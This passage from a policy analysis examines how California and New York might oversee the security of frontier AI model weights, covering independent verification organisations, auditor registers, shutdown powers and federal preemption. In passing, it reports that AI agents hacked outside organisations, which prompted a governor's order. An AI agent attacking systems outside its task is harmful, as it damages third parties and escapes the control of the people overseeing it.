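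A public register could also help spies by identifying people who may have seen the defences of several AI companies. GovOps could reduce this risk by publishing the names of firms but not individual staff, if the act allows it.

GovOps estimated that the register would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025). That estimate was for an earlier draft of the bill, but even the lower figure is eight times what Cal OES receives for SB 53. Registration fees may recover some of the cost. California could spend far more on supervising auditors than on reading what AI developers send it.

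### Approving experts without being one

Before GovOps can approve an IVO, it has to consider whether the applicant employs people with "sufficient technical expertise". Its officials need some way of recognising people who know how to steal weights from a computing cluster, though they do not need to know how themselves.

The agencies could screen assessors by certificates and years of experience, which would exclude obvious amateurs. This would not work well at the highest security levels, because RAND wants SL4 testers to have dealt with foreign intelligence services, and much of that experience is secret. An applicant might be unable to describe it, and GovOps would be unable to check the description. A federal agency could confirm the experience, and SB 813 tells GovOps to consult federal agencies where appropriate.

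A practical exam might work better. GovOps could commission a small practice cluster with 20 planted flaws and see how many each applicant found in two weeks. Officials with no security training could mark the results. GovOps would still need a very good engineer to build the cluster, and the exam would not test whether applicants could find flaws the engineer had not thought of.

SB 813 offers one source of engineers by requiring GovOps to convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Those engineers know where copies of the weights exist and which programs can read them, and hardly anyone in state government does. But they would also help choose the people who might assess their employers. As rivals, they have some reason to keep each other honest, but they all benefit if the assessors are lenient.

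Another difficulty is that SB 813 requires an IVO to have expertise in the risks "posed by" a model, such as helping someone make a weapon, whereas theft is a risk to the model. The act mentions cybersecurity only in listing lapses in an IVO's own security as grounds for suspension and in letting IVOs redact their reports. GovOps could therefore approve a team of biologists as an IVO. A developer could then truthfully tell the public that a state-approved assessor had examined its model, and few people would realise that nobody had checked how well the weights were protected.

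GovOps could avoid this by approving assessors for particular subjects, such as weight security, and requiring them to say which subjects they covered.

### Assessors before a standard

Assessors of weight security also need standards to compare a company against. When legislators considered AB 1405 in July 2025, the California Chamber of Commerce called it premature because the field had no objective standards for judging an auditor's work, according to Citizen Portal, a site that summarises public meetings. The Chamber warned that a register of auditors without clear standards would lead to inconsistent audits and distrust.

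The Chamber often opposes new regulation, but supporters of more regulation have raised a similar problem. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's critique of OpenAI's proposal for a federal framework, argues that the obligations the proposal lists are really a sequence with "unstated prerequisites". Outside audits are among the requirements that depend on earlier steps.

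California should set a minimum level of security for weights before it sets criteria for assessors. GovOps must publish those criteria in 2027, but no state rule sets a minimum. An IVO could still use RAND's levels. But if one IVO measured a developer against SL3 and another measured a rival against the rival's own modest framework, both could report success, though the results would mean very different things.

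### What the November report would add

GovOps released its report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on 18 November. Newsom had ordered it in September, after AI agents hacked outside organisations. In the order, he asked about placing IVOs inside developers' offices, independent checks of their frameworks, a "kill switch" and a wider definition of a critical safety incident. GovOps led the work and consulted Cal OES and four outside experts, according to the governor. The governor's short biographies of the four list experience in technology companies, law, ethics and White House policy, but not in computer security or counter-intelligence.

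The most important recommendation for weights is that the state, not the companies, should set baseline standards for both security and safety, and that IVOs should verify that companies meet them. Poor protection of weights could then be illegal in itself, which it is not under SB 53 or the RAISE Act. Companies would also have to accept independent checks at every stage of training, development and deployment. That would remove the argument that SB 53 stops covering a model's weights once the model launches.

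Much depends on the security level the state chooses. Lost Coast Outpost reported that the standards should refer to national and international ones. NIST SP 800-171, the best-known national standard for protecting sensitive files on contractors' systems, would do little to stop a foreign intelligence service. SL4 would do much more, but companies might need years to reach it. The state could set SL3 now and announce a date for SL4, which would at least give developers a reason to start slow work such as replacing hardware.

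The report's other proposals would help less directly:

| Recommendation | Effect on the oversight of weight security |
|---|---|
| Incident reports within 48 hours instead of 15 days | The developer that found traces of spies on 1 March would have to report by 3 March, but only if the new definition covered thefts that had not yet hurt anyone |
| Protection for contractors and former employees who report problems | Someone who maintains the servers could tell the state about a shared password |
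| Power to license auditors and revoke their licences | Auditors would have more to lose from a careless report |
| State officials possibly assigning auditors to companies | Companies could no longer reward lenient auditors with repeat business |
| Counting companies with large AI research spending as large developers, whatever their revenue | Well-funded start-ups would have to describe how they protect their weights |
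| Power to order an emergency shutdown | None over a stolen copy, which would keep running on the thief's machines |

The shutdown power could have a useful side effect for assessors of weight security. To prove that it can turn a model off everywhere, a developer has to know where every copy is running. Assessors need the same information, and many companies would probably find it hard to produce.

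Assessors based in developers' offices would notice more than visitors and could watch how staff behave when a deadline is close. But a permanent outsider near the weights would break RAND's SL4 rules and would be another person a spy might recruit. The sensible compromise is to let assessors see logs, plans and access lists but keep them out of the rooms and systems that hold the weights.

Outside checks on weight security may also be delayed. AVERI, a non-profit that promotes outside audits of frontier AI, welcomed the report and agreed that IVOs should first monitor steps toward recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI (Governor of California, *What they are saying*, 2026). That is a reasonable first priority, but it could occupy the few good assessors for years.

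Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, praised the report but noted that it leaves the Legislature to settle who pays the IVOs and who selects them. Those choices would decide how independent the assessors are. The governor's list of recommendations includes no figures for staff or money. The report suggests funding CalCompute, a public computing service, through a surcharge on the fees developers pay auditors. If developers paid outside firms the $6.8 million a year estimated earlier for inspecting five companies, a 10% surcharge would raise $680,000 for CalCompute, slightly more than Cal OES receives for SB 53.

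### What needs no new law

All of the November recommendations depend on legislators, but Cal OES could make improvements under the present act. Ziosi and colleagues, whose advisers included Mark Ghilarducci, a former director of Cal OES, identified several early choices that will affect California for years, including how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort information about incidents. The Carnegie report also recommended strengthening the state's system of outside evaluation and assessment.

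Cal OES could publish a two-page guide to the facts about weight security that a good framework contains, such as how many people and automated accounts can copy the weights. Writing it would take one person a few weeks. The guide would have to be voluntary, because California law does not let agencies enforce informal guidance as if it were a regulation. Still, a company that ignored it would stand out if its rivals followed it.

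The same report notes that SB 53 inspired similar frameworks in New York and in Illinois, where the law is SB 315. Because the three states deal with the same few companies, an outside audit obtained by one would be useful to the other two. Narayan proposes that New York share safety reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. The states could send audits securely through the same platform, at little cost and without a new law.

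DFS would find it easy to exchange reports with other agencies because it already shares confidential files with other states' bank regulators. Cal OES is not a financial regulator, so it would need an arrangement for access, and SB 53 limits what it could share in return. The reports would still contain almost nothing about weight security.

Sharing staff would help more. Bank regulators from different states often examine a company together and divide the work. California and New York could likewise form one joint team of specialists, but both would first need the legal power to inspect developers.

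### What only the federal government knows

Even a team like that would lack information about the attackers. A federal intelligence agency may know that a foreign service has bought details of a flaw in one brand of network equipment, or has approached engineers at one company. Without that knowledge, an assessor would work through RAND's list of 38 attack methods, which is already more than two years old, instead of checking that equipment first.

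Some of this knowledge can reach the states. Federal agencies share warnings through fusion centres, and state officials can obtain security clearances. But the federal agencies decide what to pass on, and they have little reason to tell Cal OES about a threat to an AI company when they can tell the company directly. Warning the company may be the best way to prevent the theft, but it does not help a state official decide whether the company's framework is truthful.

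The licensing of radioactive materials is a better model. Most states, including California and New York, license the materials that hospitals and factories use, under agreements with the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which reviews the states' programmes and can take the work back. A federal agency could work with states in a similar way on weight security, by writing the standard, training state inspectors and having its own staff handle the most secret parts. Congress would have to create such a system, and the main proposals there would reduce the states' role.

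### Will Congress override the states?

When Newsom released the November report, Congress had not passed either draft bill on state AI laws. The House draft would block those laws for three years, and the Senate draft would replace them with federal power over releases. Any bill not passed before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal them.

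*Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, suggests that state laws could serve as a model for the federal law that replaces them. It found that the strictest state bills failed, while more modest ones that mirror what companies already do became law. A federal law built on that model would probably require companies to publish frameworks, as the state laws do. Companies would save the cost of dealing with several states, but nobody would gain the right to inspect how they protect their weights.

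The Senate draft's power to block releases would not fill that gap. An official deciding whether a model is safe to release would mostly study how it behaves. Spies may also want the model months before release, when a copy would give their government the longest lead.

Preemption would do the most damage in New York, where it would probably end the fee that funds DIGIT. In California, it would end two positions at Cal OES and, with them, a channel that developers have little duty to use. It would also end the chance to build on the two laws, which would be a larger loss.

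### Should states be doing this at all?

Critics can make a good case against state oversight of weight security without claiming that the danger is exaggerated. Defending companies against foreign intelligence services is a national job, and the federal government has the classified information, the laboratories and most of the people with relevant experience. A state that hires some of those people may take them from an agency where they were more useful. If several states inspected the same company, each would hold records of its security weaknesses, in agencies that struggle to hire security staff. One careless state could expose those weaknesses even if the others protected their records. A weak inspection might also be worse than none if it persuaded the public or the company's directors that the weights were safe.

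Supporters of state oversight reply that the federal government may be better qualified, but no federal agency routinely inspects AI developers. According to Newsom's order, 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies are in California, which gives the state a stronger claim than most to regulate them. Endorsing the November report, Governor-elect Xavier Becerra said, "The companies building this technology do not get to grade their own safety." Independent evaluation also has some support within the industry. Lost Coast Outpost reported that Tino Cuéllar, Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, who helped write the Carnegie report before joining the company, was encouraged to see the November report advance the idea.

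The critics are right about who should judge defences against the most capable spies, but spotting empty promises and checking access lists do not require secret intelligence. States should reduce the risk of leaks by holding fewer files, for example by having inspectors read records on the company's premises and take away only their conclusions. That risk does not justify leaving companies unchecked until Congress acts.

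### What could change in January

Becerra, a former state attorney general, becomes governor on 4 January 2027. He has promised to move quickly with the Legislature on "robust standards, independent verification, full incident reporting, and real shutdown authority". His first budget is due on 10 January, so Newsom's officials will have prepared most of it. Becerra will have his first real chance to change it in May.

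The dates below come from the statutes, Newsom's order and the ordinary state calendar. They show how long a promise made in January could take to have an effect at a data centre.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 7 December 2026 | California legislators can begin proposing bills for the new session |
| 1 January 2027 | SB 813 and the RAISE Act take effect, and Cal OES's first annual report is due |
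| 1 May 2027 | GovOps must publish its criteria for IVOs, eight months before SB 813 requires them |
| 1 July 2027 | Money from California's next budget becomes available |
| 1 December 2027 | GovOps must open the auditors' register, 13 months before AB 1405 requires it |
| 1 January 2028 | Most California laws passed in 2027 take effect |
| 1 January 2029 | Unregistered auditors may no longer carry out covered audits |

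On the usual timetable, California could not require outside checks of weight security before 2028. AVERI urged the governor to call a special session or use powers he already has. Legislators could also pass an urgency bill, which takes effect immediately but needs a two-thirds vote in each house.

Newsom's order stays in force after he leaves unless Becerra withdraws it, so GovOps still has a deadline two months before the new budget begins. SB 813 provided no funding, so existing staff will write the criteria unless legislators have found money elsewhere.

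New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January, the month the new Legislature starts work. Bills from the old Legislature lapse, so sponsors will have to reintroduce the RAISE Act 2.0, which provides for licensed examiners. If it passes, New York, like GovOps, will have to decide which examiners know enough to judge a defence against spies. The two states could save time by agreeing on one test. GovOps has until 1 May to write the first version.
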